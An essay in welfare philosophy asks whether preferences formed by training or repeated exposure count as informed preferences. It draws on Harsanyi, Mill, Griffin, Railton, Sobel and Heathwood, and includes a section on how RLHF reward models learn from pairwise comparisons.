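# Whether Preferences Formed by Training Count as Informed Preferences

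## Informed preferences and the problem of trained taste

An informed preference is one a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Many welfare economists and philosophers hold that these preferences, rather than her actual ones, determine what is good for her. A trained preference is one that exists only because of training, practice or repeated exposure. Examples include a taste for string quartets, a potter's liking for a certain glaze, and an appetite for whatever an app has shown someone every day for a year. Theorists disagree on whether a trained preference can be an informed one. This is a question in the theory of welfare, but it now also matters in practice because engineers build AI systems whose goals come from records of what people prefer.

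### From happiness to informed preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. Preferring tea to coffee doesn't make tea better. A preference also differs from a choice, since a person can prefer one lottery prize to another without being able to choose which she wins.

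The early utilitarians measured how well a life went by its balance of pleasure over pain, which they called "utility." In the early twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, and proposed that social scientists use the order in which people rank things instead. On the view that grew out of this, a utility function only represents a person's ranking. It assigns larger numbers to the things she prefers, but those numbers don't measure how she feels.

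In his 1992 working paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gave another reason for basing utility on preferences rather than happiness. He argued that people want actual love and success, and would refuse a fool's paradise that felt exactly the same. Similarly, he held that parents who make sacrifices for a child mostly want the child to be happy, and that their own happiness is a side effect.

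Satisfying a person's actual preferences, the ones they now show by choice or statement, doesn't always benefit them. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines that he is dying for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If his life goes well when he gets what he wants, the pie should be good for him, but it plainly isn't. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, collects the other standard complaints: people rank options inconsistently, change their ranking when the same options are framed differently, and adapt to bad circumstances. The usual repair is to appeal to what people would want if they were better informed. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in a passage of *The Methods of Ethics* that Heathwood quotes, was already writing about what a person would desire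 given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having the thing.

Harsanyi defines a person's *informed preferences* as the hypothetical preferences he would have if he had all the relevant information and had made full use of it. An actual preference that agrees with them also counts as informed, and one that disagrees is a *mistaken preference*. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers medicine B because he believes it is the best, when it would do almost nothing for him. His informed preference is for A, because he would want it if he knew the medical facts.

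Part of the appeal of using informed preferences is that they don't bring in anyone else's values. The doctor who overrules Ron's request for B does so because of something Ron himself wants. Harsanyi thought it a moral imposition to judge a competent adult's interests by an outsider's preferences, and he couldn't see what a rational argument for doing so would look like.

Not everyone accepts the repair. Heathwood describes a way to do without it, on which eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad overall because it frustrates many later desires, such as the desire not to be sick. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that Harsanyi's reasoning for moving from actual to informed preferences, if followed through, leads back to happiness. Writers also use "informed" differently. Fumagalli keeps the word for preferences that people can form on accurate but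 possibly incomplete information, and calls the fully informed kind "ideal". Harsanyi's definition requires *all* the relevant information, so it is closer to Fumagalli's "ideal".

### What the facts leave alone

Ron's case is easy because Ron and his better-informed self both want to get well, so correcting one belief also corrects his preference. Tastes are different because someone can find string quartets dull without believing anything false about them.

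Harsanyi writes that once all the factual assumptions are in place, psychological drives and not reason give desires their direction. Correct information is the same for everybody, so if two fully informed people still want different things, the difference must come from their innate drives, life experiences and social influences. Experience shapes desires through a largely unconscious learning process in which satisfaction strengthens a behaviour and frustration weakens it. One of his examples is an engineering student who takes up mathematics as a tool for calculation and comes to love it for its own sake. He thinks such changes can make a life richer, but that the same process can also make money-making or keeping fit the centre of a person's life, against that person's informed preferences. His definition of informed preferences, however, specifies only what information a person should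 have, not what experience she should have had.

The philosopher James Griffin used caviar to raise a problem for informed preferences. A man who doesn't like caviar might love it after training his palate. If being "fully informed" includes knowing how caviar tastes to a trained palate, then his informed preference is for caviar, which implies that a host who serves it to him tonight does him a favour. Griffin objected that this is no favour, because the man may need the training to get any enjoyment from the caviar. Harsanyi answered that the informed preference must be conditional. The man has a strong liking for caviar eaten with a trained palate and none for caviar eaten with an untrained one.

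That answer is right about what to serve tonight, but it doesn't settle whether the man should train his palate, or whether training would make him better informed or merely different. One could let him rank a course of training followed by years of caviar against not bothering, but he would have to use either his untrained taste or his trained one, and the two may give different rankings.

Harsanyi's second method fails at the same point as his first. To estimate what someone would want if she were better informed, he suggests looking at people who know the thing well. If they value it highly, she probably would too. But he makes an exception for people who can't take full advantage of the benefit, such as those who lack the education to enjoy some of the greatest works of literature. People whose taste hasn't been trained yet ordinarily lack that education, so the exception applies to them.

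### Mara's two years

Suppose Mara values a pop concert at 5 and a string quartet at 2. She spends a year with a teacher who plays her quartets and points out what to listen for. Afterwards she values the pop concert at 4 and the quartet at 9.

In another version of the year, Mara has no teacher. She starts from the same numbers, 5 for the pop concert and 2 for the clips on a certain app. The app shows her its clips repeatedly, and by the end of the year she values them at 9 and the concert at 4.

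| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided listening:** string quartet | 2 | 9 |
| **Guided listening:** pop concert | 5 | 4 |
| **The app:** its own clips | 2 | 9 |
| **The app:** pop concert | 5 | 4 |

Decision theorists use gambles to give these numbers meaning. If an evening at home counts as 0, then Mara's values before the year, 5 for the pop concert and 2 for the quartet, mean that she is indifferent between a sure seat at the quartet and a gamble with a 40% chance of the pop concert and a 60% chance of staying in, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. After the guided year, her values are 4 for the pop concert and 9 for the quartet, so a sure pop concert is worth the same to her as a 44% chance of the quartet and otherwise staying in, since 4/9 is about 0.44. Such gambles fix how her values compare within one period, but they don't supply a common unit across the year, so the claim that her 9 afterwards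 is more than her 5 before is an assumption of the example.

Both of Mara's new preferences are trained, and the word implies no approval. A trained preference is *cultivated* if it deserves to guide what others do for her and *distorted* if it does not. Saying that the teacher cultivated Mara's taste and the app distorted it therefore states a judgment without justifying it. The justification has to come from something other than the columns of numbers, which are identical.

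Mara's higher valuation of the quartet may come from a change in belief. Suppose that before the guided year she saw one chance in eight that the quartet would turn out to be a 9 for her and seven chances in eight that it would be a 1. Her expected value was then 9/8 + 7/8 = 2. If a year of listening showed her that it was a 9, her valuation would rise without any change in taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this doxastic preference change, in which a person's beliefs change but her valuation of each fully described possibility stays the same. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing are consistent with stable preferences of this sort. The other reading is that the quartet really was a 2 for Mara, and the year changed her taste. The encyclopedia leans toward this reading for the refinement of taste, which it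 describes as hard to understand without a real change of preference. But the same arithmetic works just as well for the clips, since Mara may have been unsure about those too.

Asking Mara whether her preference is informed also doesn't help, because she will say yes after either year. Harsanyi concedes in a footnote that a person works out her own informed preferences from the best information she has, which is the same information that formed her actual preferences, so to her the two are the same.

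An outsider could tell Mara how the app picks its clips, who earns money from them and how many evenings she has spent watching them. If she then lost interest, her earlier preference would be mistaken in Harsanyi's sense, and her case would be as easy as Ron's. Or she might keep watching but wish, after careful thought, that she could stop. Harsanyi takes a drug user's considered judgement, rather than his behaviour, to show what he really prefers, and the same reasoning could apply to Mara. The case is hard if she hears all of this, thinks it over and still wants the clips.

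### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Engineers meet the same difficulty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, an AI training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. The engineers use these comparisons to build a *reward model*, a second model that scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

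The step from comparisons to numbers usually relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows. Each item $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If we treat Mara's values as scores, the gap between the pop concert and the quartet before the year is 5 − 2 = 3, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95, that she picks the pop concert. The remaining 5% allows for noise, since people don't always choose the same way.

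In practice nobody knows the scores, so training infers them from the choices. The reward model starts with poor guesses. For each recorded comparison, it incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made. With scores of 5 and 2, the penalty is about 0.05 if the person chose the pop concert and about 3.05 if they chose the quartet. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty across all the comparisons as low as it can.

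Only differences between scores matter in this method, as Lambert points out, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Scores of 9 and 4 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 5 and 0, so we can't tell from Mara's comparisons after the guided year whether she has come to love quartets or gone off pop. In Lambert's account of how companies collect the data, a preferred answer is also often only the better of those on offer, all of which may be wrong. A comparison records which item won but not how the judge came to like it. A reward model trained on Mara's choices after the app year would therefore predict that clips beat pop concerts with probability 0.993, the same probability as for quartets after the guided year.

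The formula also assumes one fixed score per item. Suppose half of Mara's comparisons date from before the guided year and half from after it. She picks the quartet over the pop concert about 5% of the time before and 99% after, or 52% overall. A reward model fitted only to the pooled choices will score the two concerts almost equally, with the quartet ahead by about 0.08, even though Mara was not close to indifferent in either period.

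Giving feedback can itself train a person's tastes, so the problem is more than stale data. Mara has to listen to two quartets to compare them, and an app that shows her clips to learn which she likes may also change what she likes. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert states flatly that preferences "drift during and after labeling", though he gives no figures in the lecture. He counts this drift among the reasons why the theorem engineers use to justify a single score does not strictly apply. If the drift is real, somebody has to decide which of Mara's preferences the reward model should learn, which is the same question raised by the teacher and the app.

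### Four positions

On one view, a trained preference counts if the training left the person better informed, including about what the thing is like for someone able to appreciate it. On a second view, what counts is what she genuinely prefers now, with her factual errors corrected, however she came to prefer it. On a third view, we should discount preferences that formed in the wrong way, including many adaptive preferences, which have shifted to fit the options a person believes she has. On the last view, a preference deserves weight if its object is worth wanting.

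## The view that training makes a person better informed

Someone who finds string quartets dull may still know every fact about them that a book could teach her, such as when Haydn wrote his and how the four players divide the work. But she doesn't know how a quartet sounds to a listener who can follow it. That knowledge seems relevant if she is deciding whether quartets should have a place in the next twenty years of her life, and she can get it only by learning to listen.

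The case for treating trained preferences as the best informed ones builds on that thought. If an informed preference requires all the relevant information, as Harsanyi held, then it requires knowing what a thing is like for someone able to appreciate it, and only training supplies that knowledge. So when a trained and an untrained listener disagree about quartets, the untrained listener's preference is less informed. Saying so doesn't require looking down on her. Like Ron with his two medicines, she lacks relevant information, but she can't get it just by being told. The standard is still internal to her, as Harsanyi wanted, because it depends on what she herself would prefer after training.

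The argument covers only what a year of lessons reveals about quartets, however, and not any change it makes in Mara's taste itself.

### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill gave this view its best-known form in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had said that the doctrine that life has no higher end than pleasure was "worthy only of swine." Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and that people who have experienced two pleasures can tell us which is better. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they would choose it even knowing that it brought more discontent, and wouldn't trade it for any amount of the other that they were capable of having, Mill says its quality is so much higher that quantity hardly matters. If they disagree, the majority decides.

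Mill counts only the preferences of people who are "equally acquainted with, and equally capable of appreciating and enjoying, both" kinds of pleasure. Someone who has sat through one string quartet wouldn't qualify, and neither would someone who loved pop at fifteen but can't stand it now. The fool's preference for being a fool rather than Socrates doesn't count because he knows only one side of the question.

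Mill also thought that only people who have experienced two pleasures can judge which is better. Even to learn which of two pains is sharper, we have to ask people who have felt both. This is a good argument against trusting such people's reports about the strength of a feeling while dismissing their reports about its quality.

An obvious problem is that many people who know the higher pleasures choose the lower ones. Mill attributes some of these choices to weakness. He says people take the nearer pleasure knowing it is less valuable, just as they ruin their health knowing that health matters more. Others start out enthusiastic about noble things and sink into indolence as they age. Mill believes they lost the capacity for higher pleasures before they gave them up. He calls that capacity "a very tender plant, easily killed", and thinks it soon dies in most young people whose work and company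 don't exercise it. They then turn to lower pleasures because they can't get, or can no longer enjoy, any others. He doubts whether anyone who stayed equally open to both ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower".

Mill may be right that many people who switch from higher to lower pleasures have lost the capacity for the higher ones, since readers do lose the habit of reading. But he offers no sign of this loss other than the switch itself. If switching is the only sign, nobody could ever testify against the higher pleasures. The claim needs an independent check, such as whether the lapsed reader can still follow and enjoy a difficult poem. Mill's requirement that a judge be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures also rules out a concertgoer who can no longer bear pop.

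Mill calls the preference of his judges "an unquestionable fact" but cites no survey. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, defends him by arguing that he never set out to prove it. His opponents already believed that poetry was worth more than childish games, and he only wanted to show that a utilitarian could agree with them. That defence is fair to Mill, but anyone who wants to use his test now has to gather evidence of what the judges prefer.

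Comparing pleasures fairly takes care. Kristin Schaupp, one of the critics whom Saunders answers, points out that a person who wouldn't give up reading for any amount of chocolate may want some of each. Saunders agrees, and says that a proper test sets an amount of one pleasure against an amount of the other, without the option of having both. He thinks Mill went wrong by moving from comparing two pleasures to comparing two whole ways of living. The fool's life lacks variety as well as philosophy, and either lack could explain why someone would refuse to swap places with him.

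### Whether the judges detect value or create it

Suppose the judges prefer quartets. Their preference could be evidence that quartets are better, just as a good thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature. Or it could be what makes quartets better, in which case there was no fact about whether they were better until the judges preferred them. Saunders names Elijah Millgram as an interpreter who takes the second possibility seriously. Saunders himself rejects it, since we ordinarily suppose that competent judges prefer something because it is better.

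In *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, Clark (2010) also takes the judges' authority to be evidential, and he explains what training does to them. He describes taste as a set of "skilled passions". Like hearing, it is a way of learning about the world that we don't wholly control. Like anger, it presents things as good or bad, and like a skill, it improves with practice. His example is Miles Davis's "Flamenco Sketches", which a new listener may hear as a pleasant noise. Because she enjoys it, she returns to it, listens more closely and reads about the players. In time she hears how the piece works and what in particular is beautiful about it. Similarly, an oil painter sees a difference between zinc white and flake white that other people miss.

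If taste works like this, training clearly makes a person better informed. But Clark adds that practice can degrade a sensibility as well as sharpen it, and his main example is training that went wrong. Mill's father educated him from childhood to want social and political reform. In the autumn of 1826, aged twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all those reforms happened at once, and found that he wouldn't. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth. Clark thinks Mill discovered that his upbringing had given him alien desires and neglected his real needs. One could also say that Mill's tastes changed from politics to poetry, and that neither set was truer than the other. Clark replies that Mill experienced the change as a liberation. This is weak evidence, for the same reason that Mara's own verdict on either of her two years was weak evidence.

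Each way of understanding the judges has a problem. The philosopher David Enoch showed this in 2005 with the example of a watch, in a passage that a commenter quoted below Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post on theories of this kind. We want a watch to have a charged battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because whatever the watch showed would be right. Similarly, if preferring a thing is what makes it valuable, it's hard to see why a trained preference should count for more than an untrained one. Treating the judges as detectors avoids this problem, since it makes sense to want good detectors. But then the preference matters only as a sign of something else, and whoever defends it has to say what is good about quartets. That brings her close to the view that a preference deserves weight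 when its object is worth wanting.

### Griffin, Brandt and Railton

Griffin, who came up with the caviar problem, tried to avoid choosing between desire and value. In *Well-Being* (1986) he held that a person's life goes well when she fulfils her informed desires, and he counted a desire as informed if she forms it by appreciating the nature of its object. Someone could know all the facts about quartets and still not form an informed desire for them, because she hasn't grasped what there is in them to like. Clark's jazz listener meets the standard after enough listening. Griffin saw that if features of the quartet produce the desire, one might say that those features make it good and leave the desire out. He answered that understanding and desire develop together and neither comes first.

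Other philosophers tried to describe the improved point of view without mentioning appreciation. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), imagined a person who repeatedly and vividly confronts her desires with the relevant facts. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and thought a desire was rational if it would survive the process. He limited the facts to those that the science and public evidence of her day could supply. Loeb (1995) objects that this limit makes a person's good depend on when she lives. A further problem for tastes is that Brandt's procedure involves repetition, as training does, but only requires the person to go over facts about quartets, not to hear one properly.

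In a 1986 paper, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully and vividly informed version of her would want her *actual* self to want. Philosophers call this informed version an ideal adviser. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the actual person, rather than for herself, because well-informed people often want things that are no use to anyone else. A fully informed Mara might want to spend her evenings on very difficult quartets, but want her untrained self to start with something easier. The proposal also gives the right result in the caviar case. An adviser with a trained palate would tell the man to skip the caviar tonight, and might or might not tell him to start training.

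But the adviser has to know more than facts. Norlin (1995), reviewing the debate, describes her as someone who comprehends a person's situation and the lives open to that person "both intellectually and imaginatively". To advise Mara, she has to know what quartets are like for a trained listener, and also what the alternatives are like for the people who know them best, such as pottery for a potter or silence for a monk.

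### One adviser, many trained tastes

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is "unworkable". His objection rests on the same premise that made trained taste seem informed, that some experiences give people information they can't get any other way. If so, an adviser can't learn enough to compare the various lives by reading reports of them, and would have to live them.

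The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember each, but those memories would change how she experiences the next life. After forty years in concert halls, she hears four familiar chords in a pop song that would sound new to an untrained Mara. She is supposed to find out what the pop lover's life is like for the pop lover, but she is living the life of a quartet lover who goes to pop concerts. To have the right experience, she would have to be without what the other lives taught her.

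Perhaps the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. Each experience is then accurate, but she judges each life while knowing only that one, so she still has to compare them at the end. The pop concerts she remembers will seem thin if she compares the lives with trained ears, and the quartets will seem dull if she does it with untrained ears. Being fully informed doesn't settle whether her ears should be trained when she makes the comparison.

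She might instead combine the judgments she would make from inside each life. Suppose one of her selves has the values Mara held before the guided year, another has the values Mara held after it, and both assign an evening at home a value of 0. The result then depends on how she combines their judgments.

| Way of combining the two verdicts | Pop concert | Quartet |
|---|---|---|
| Add the values | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
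| Set each self's favourite to 10, then add | 10 + 4.4 = 14.4 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| One vote each | 1 | 1 |

Quartets win, then pop wins, then they tie. More information about quartets or pop wouldn't tell the adviser which row to use.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar difficulty about who the adviser is. The adviser must compare lives, some of which a person would live as a different sort of person, with different traits and sensitivities. Appreciating one of those lives may require traits that prevent the adviser from appreciating another. Rosati also doubts that an actual person would recognise such an adviser's judgements as having authority over her. If a version of Mara with five hundred trained tastes tells her to take up bell-ringing, Mara can reasonably ask what that has to do with her. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), makes the related point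 that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

Defenders have answered Rosati's objections about authority. She assumes that a thing can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it, and Sarch (2011) argues that all five of her arguments for views of this kind fail. Rosati also complains that full-information theories tie a person to the motives she has now, leaving no room for the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among those motives. If Mara already hopes to become someone who loves serious music, her adviser can take that hope into account. Gwern's post also credits Beaulieu with the claim that a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate viewpoints she no longer holds. People can do this a little, but I can remember that I once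 loved a band without knowing how much weight that love should have against what I think of the band today.

A broader reply is that Sobel demands too much. Gwern reads him as requiring an infallible adviser, and notes that no method of judging lives could provide one. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern summarises, has the adviser compare lives two at a time, with a points system to handle ties. Campbell accepts a rough ranking, since people choose between flavours of ice cream without perfect precision. This works for lives that are close in value, but it doesn't help much with Mara, because her two selves have clear and opposite rankings, and greater precision wouldn't make them agree.

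Anton Tupa goes further, also according to Gwern's summary. He thinks a judge can assess a life without living it, because knowing what something is like isn't an important part of evaluating it. If he is right, the adviser no longer needs to hold incompatible tastes. But trained Mara also loses her advantage over untrained Mara, which was supposed to be that she knew what quartets are like. It is hard to claim that experience informs people while denying that the adviser needs all of it.

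### What training removes, and who completes it

These objections concern an imaginary adviser. Others apply to ordinary people who have had ordinary training.

Training can spoil simpler pleasures. Mara valued a pop concert at 5 before the guided year and at 4 afterwards. She may now hear faults that were always there, or she may have lost some ability to enjoy herself. Either way, the year left her better off only if she can hear quartets often enough. Suppose she hears a quartet, which she now values at 9, on a fraction *p* of her evenings out and goes to pop concerts on the rest. Her average evening is then worth 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 5*p*. Before the lessons it was worth 5, so she has gained only if *p* is more than one fifth, assuming that her numbers mean the same in both years. In a town with a quartet recital twice a year, she would be better off untrained. Clips are available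 every night, so by this measure she gained more from the app than from the teacher. Mill's judges can't help here, since they only say which pleasure is better once a person can enjoy both. Railton's adviser at least considers whether Mara should acquire the taste at all.

Another problem is that the people who finish a course of training are mostly those who liked it. Imagine that 100 people start a course in listening to quartets. Thirty come to love quartets and finish the course. Of the other seventy, sixty drop out and ten finish. Of the forty who finish, 75% prefer quartets to pop, so a majority of Mill's judges declares quartets the better pleasure. Yet only 30% of the people who started came to prefer them. Mill could reply that the sixty who left never learned enough to judge. He may be right, but then the judges can tell Mara only what quartets offer to people who take to them,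 and she doesn't know whether she would. For much the same reason, a careful drug trial keeps track of the patients who stop taking the drug.

The finishers may also be wrong about themselves. The philosopher Kevin Melchionne distinguishes tastes a person discovers she has from acquired tastes, which she develops on purpose by deciding to like something, such as whisky or modern opera, and working at it. He compares this to deliberately getting oneself to believe something, or to the way preferences adapt to what is available, and he allows that self-deception can play a part. A person who badly wants to be an opera lover may mistake relief at having understood the second act for enjoyment of it. Melchionne still thinks acquired taste has a place in developing taste as a whole, though relying on it too heavily can distort the result. This worry applies more to the guided year than to the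 app year, because Mara was trying to like quartets and had a teacher to please, whereas she wasn't trying to like clips.

### Settling for less than full information

Fumagalli concedes much of this. He calls the fully informed version of the theory extreme and untenable, and notes that Sobel, Rosati and Loeb aim their criticisms at that version. His more modest version allows gaps in a person's knowledge, as long as her information is accurate, her judgement careful and her preferences reasonably consistent. How much she needs to know can vary with the person and the choice, but she doesn't have to live many different lives.

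He also answers economists who complain that such theories assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us. He replies that we can say what conditions a preference should meet without supposing that anyone already has a complete set of preferences that meet them. He points to a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with circumstances that don't affect her welfare, such as how someone presents the options, they leave the ranking open unless one of the choices was a demonstrable mistake.

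This is a sensible way to deal with framing effects, but it gives little support to the idea that trained preferences are better informed. Mara picks the pop concert before her lessons and the quartet after them. If we treat the lessons as another changeable circumstance, neither concert is unambiguously better, so the method doesn't rank them. We can't call her earlier choice a mistake either. In Bernheim's account, a mistaken choice rests on a view of the options that conflicts with the information available to the chooser, and what a quartet is like to a trained ear wasn't available to Mara before her lessons.

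Fumagalli's conditions also don't depend on the psychological process that formed a preference. This protects his theory from disputes about psychology, but Anita Superson would regard it as a defect, because she argues that desires deformed by oppression can pass informed-desire tests. All of Mara's preferences could meet Fumagalli's conditions, since she can hold accurate beliefs and judge carefully before the guided year, after it, and after the app year. The modest theory avoids Sobel's objection because it requires less information, but it therefore no longer provides a reason to rank her trained preference above her untrained one.

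### What the view implies for Mara

We can still check whether training has informed Mara by finding out what she can now notice, which her numbers don't measure. After a year with her teacher, she may be able to hear the viola take over the tune, or tell a tense performance from a slack one. Other people can test this by playing her two recordings and seeing whether she picks out the difference. If she can't, the lessons may have raised her valuation from 2 to 9 without teaching her much about quartets.

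We could also try her on quartets that her teacher never played. Someone who has learned to listen should get more out of at least some unfamiliar pieces, while someone who has merely got used to a dozen works will like those dozen. The test is rough because familiarity with a style can carry over too. Experiments on exposure and expertise are a better guide to how far each effect goes. The same test applies to the app. If Mara likes only the clips it showed her repeatedly, repetition probably explains her liking. Passing such tests would establish only that she has learned something, and she could become very good at hearing what goes on in quartets and still conclude that they are dull.

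None of this compares quartets with clips. Mill would need judges who know both and can still enjoy both to make that comparison, and neither version of Mara has had the other's year of training. Some people have presumably had both kinds of training, but we would have to ask them and the people who dropped out.

On this view, the teacher may have no advantage over the app. Clips have their own technique, and after a year of watching them, Mara might be able to tell a well-timed cut from a lazy one and explain why a joke works. If so, her taste for clips is informed in the same sense as her taste for quartets would be, even though a company profits from it. A critic who still thinks the app wronged her has to object to how it shaped her preference or to the clips themselves.

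## The view that present preferences decide, whatever their origin

After her year with the app, Mara has a free evening and a friend wants to treat her. Mara knows how the app works and who profits from it, and she still wants clips. On the view that present preferences decide, clips would be good for her. Her friend should correct her factual errors and otherwise go by what she wants now. It doesn't matter that a company trained her to like clips, just as it wouldn't matter that a teacher had trained her to like quartets.

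### Learned wants, and wants nobody has yet

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers create many of the wants their products satisfy, and that such wants can't be urgent. Friedrich Hayek answered him in a 1961 article, republished by the Mises Institute (2025). Hayek agreed that people wouldn't want most of what civilisation offers if they had grown up without it. He thought that, apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn what to want largely by seeing what other people enjoy. But he argued that if learned wants didn't matter, literature wouldn't either, since nobody would long for a particular novel if no one had written it.

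Hayek's argument establishes that a preference isn't defective just because it was learned. A critic of the app can accept that and still object to one way of learning, such as repetition arranged for profit. The philosopher Ben Colburn, for example, claimed that preferences formed through covert influences are defective. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replied that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with them. A critic who wants to discredit a preference by its history has to say which histories are bad and why they still matter once the person knows about them.

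The view also holds that a preference Mara doesn't yet have gives nobody a reason to act for her. In Christoph Fehige's example, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red, then give Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Her wish is satisfied, but it's hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour. The political philosopher Brian Barry made the general point in 1989 that the good of satisfying wants people already have doesn't make it good to create wants in order to satisfy them.

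### Harsanyi on present preferences

Harsanyi holds a version of this view, although he thinks many of our preferences come from conditioning, which he doesn't trust very far. In his example, a coffee drinker has enjoyed coffee every morning for years but has compared it with few other drinks and knows little about their costs or health effects. The drinker might not choose coffee if he knew more. Conditioning can also spread too widely, as when someone dislikes a stranger whose accent resembles a bad teacher's.

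Harsanyi proposes to correct both with better information. The coffee drinker can try other drinks, and the man who dislikes the stranger can learn why he does. But if he still dislikes the stranger after learning why, the definition of an informed preference doesn't exclude that dislike.

Harsanyi also restricts the theory to present preferences, to avoid difficulties that Brandt had raised about desires that change over time. On his view, a person is well off to the extent that her current experiences and circumstances, and those she can reasonably expect later, satisfy the informed preferences she has today.

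He also does not let anyone substitute a standard of their own. He imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer may rightly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities, his chances of a job, or how long his interest will last, but may not say that he chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter does not want to choose on that basis.

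For the same reason, Harsanyi rejects Brandt's test of whether a desire survives repeated, vivid confrontation with the facts. An addict's craving might survive it. Harsanyi asks why the addict should let a psychological procedure he doesn't control overrule his own judgment that he would be better off without the drug. People can differ in whether they judge themselves better off without a drug. Most patients in severe pain would presumably want strong painkillers, but Freud refused them in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly.

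### Fashionable tastes and spurious preferences

Harsanyi adds that an informed preference must be genuine. He describes two kinds of spurious preference. One comes from compulsion, as when a man washes his hands over and over against his own deeper wishes. The other comes from self-deception. Some people pretend to have a preference because it seems fashionable or sophisticated, and may eventually convince themselves they have it.

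If Mara took up quartets because people she admires love them, that motive doesn't make her preference spurious. Harsanyi thinks we generally benefit from our inclination to follow other people's example, and he allows that people can come to love for its own sake something they began for another reason, even deliberately. In his example, a lonely man looks for friends because he needs company, sees that he will do better if he really cares about them, and works on changing his attitude. Mara's taste is genuine, though trained, if she goes to recitals to impress people and ends up playing quartets at home when nobody is listening, but it is spurious if she is privately relieved whenever a recital is cancelled.

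Harsanyi also calls a preference spurious when someone has pretended to have it for so long that she no longer knows what she likes. This is less convincing because it assumes she has a different, real preference underneath. Years of pretending could have trained her to have the preference she was faking and left her with no other. Her choices when no one is watching are some evidence of what she really prefers, but people can keep up a flattering picture of themselves in private too.

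Harsanyi's test for compulsion has a similar weakness. John Rawls imagined a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. Harsanyi says that the more pointless such behaviour seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance, and he is certain that this man's does. Pointlessness is reasonable evidence of disturbance when we know little about the man. But if he turns out to be calm, well informed and delighted with his work, it is the only reason left to discount his preference. Harsanyi wouldn't let an observer overrule Peter on the ground that mathematics is worth more than history, and the grass counter seems to deserve the same protection.

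### Being disposed to get something and being attracted to it

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers a way to exclude compulsions without appealing to a deeper self. He distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed to try to get it. In the other sense, she is genuinely attracted to it, meaning that it appeals to her and she views the prospect with some pleasure or enthusiasm. Heathwood takes an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a country walk but goes with a sinking heart to sit with a depressed friend. Gosling wants to visit his friend in the behavioural sense, since he chooses to go, but he is genuinely attracted only to the walk.

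Heathwood proposes that only genuine attractions bear on how well a person's life goes. In Warren Quinn's example, a man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He sees nothing appealing about a playing radio, so on Heathwood's view turning one on does him no good. Derek Parfit describes a case in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. You wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you always have to hand. The desire and the injection are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without for an hour would leave you in great pain. Heathwood's view avoids the implication, which follows from simply adding up satisfied desires, that the drug improves your life, because the doses don't appeal to you.

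The same distinction would disqualify some trained habits, whatever their origin. If Mara opens the app whenever she sits down, but never looks forward to the clips and feels no enthusiasm while they play, then more clips don't benefit her. The same is true of a concertgoer who renews her quartet subscription every year out of habit. But if Mara looks forward to the clips, her attraction counts. Heathwood is inclined to count desires a person formed without autonomy, and he doesn't want to replace actual desires with idealised ones.

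We can't tell from Mara's numbers how much clips appeal to her. The numbers are based on the gambles she would accept, and Heathwood treats hypothetical choices as the measure of *behavioural* desire. Clips could score 9 because she is strongly disposed to choose them, even if they barely appeal to her. Economists have favoured the behavioural sense partly because they can observe choices, but Heathwood replies that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare true.

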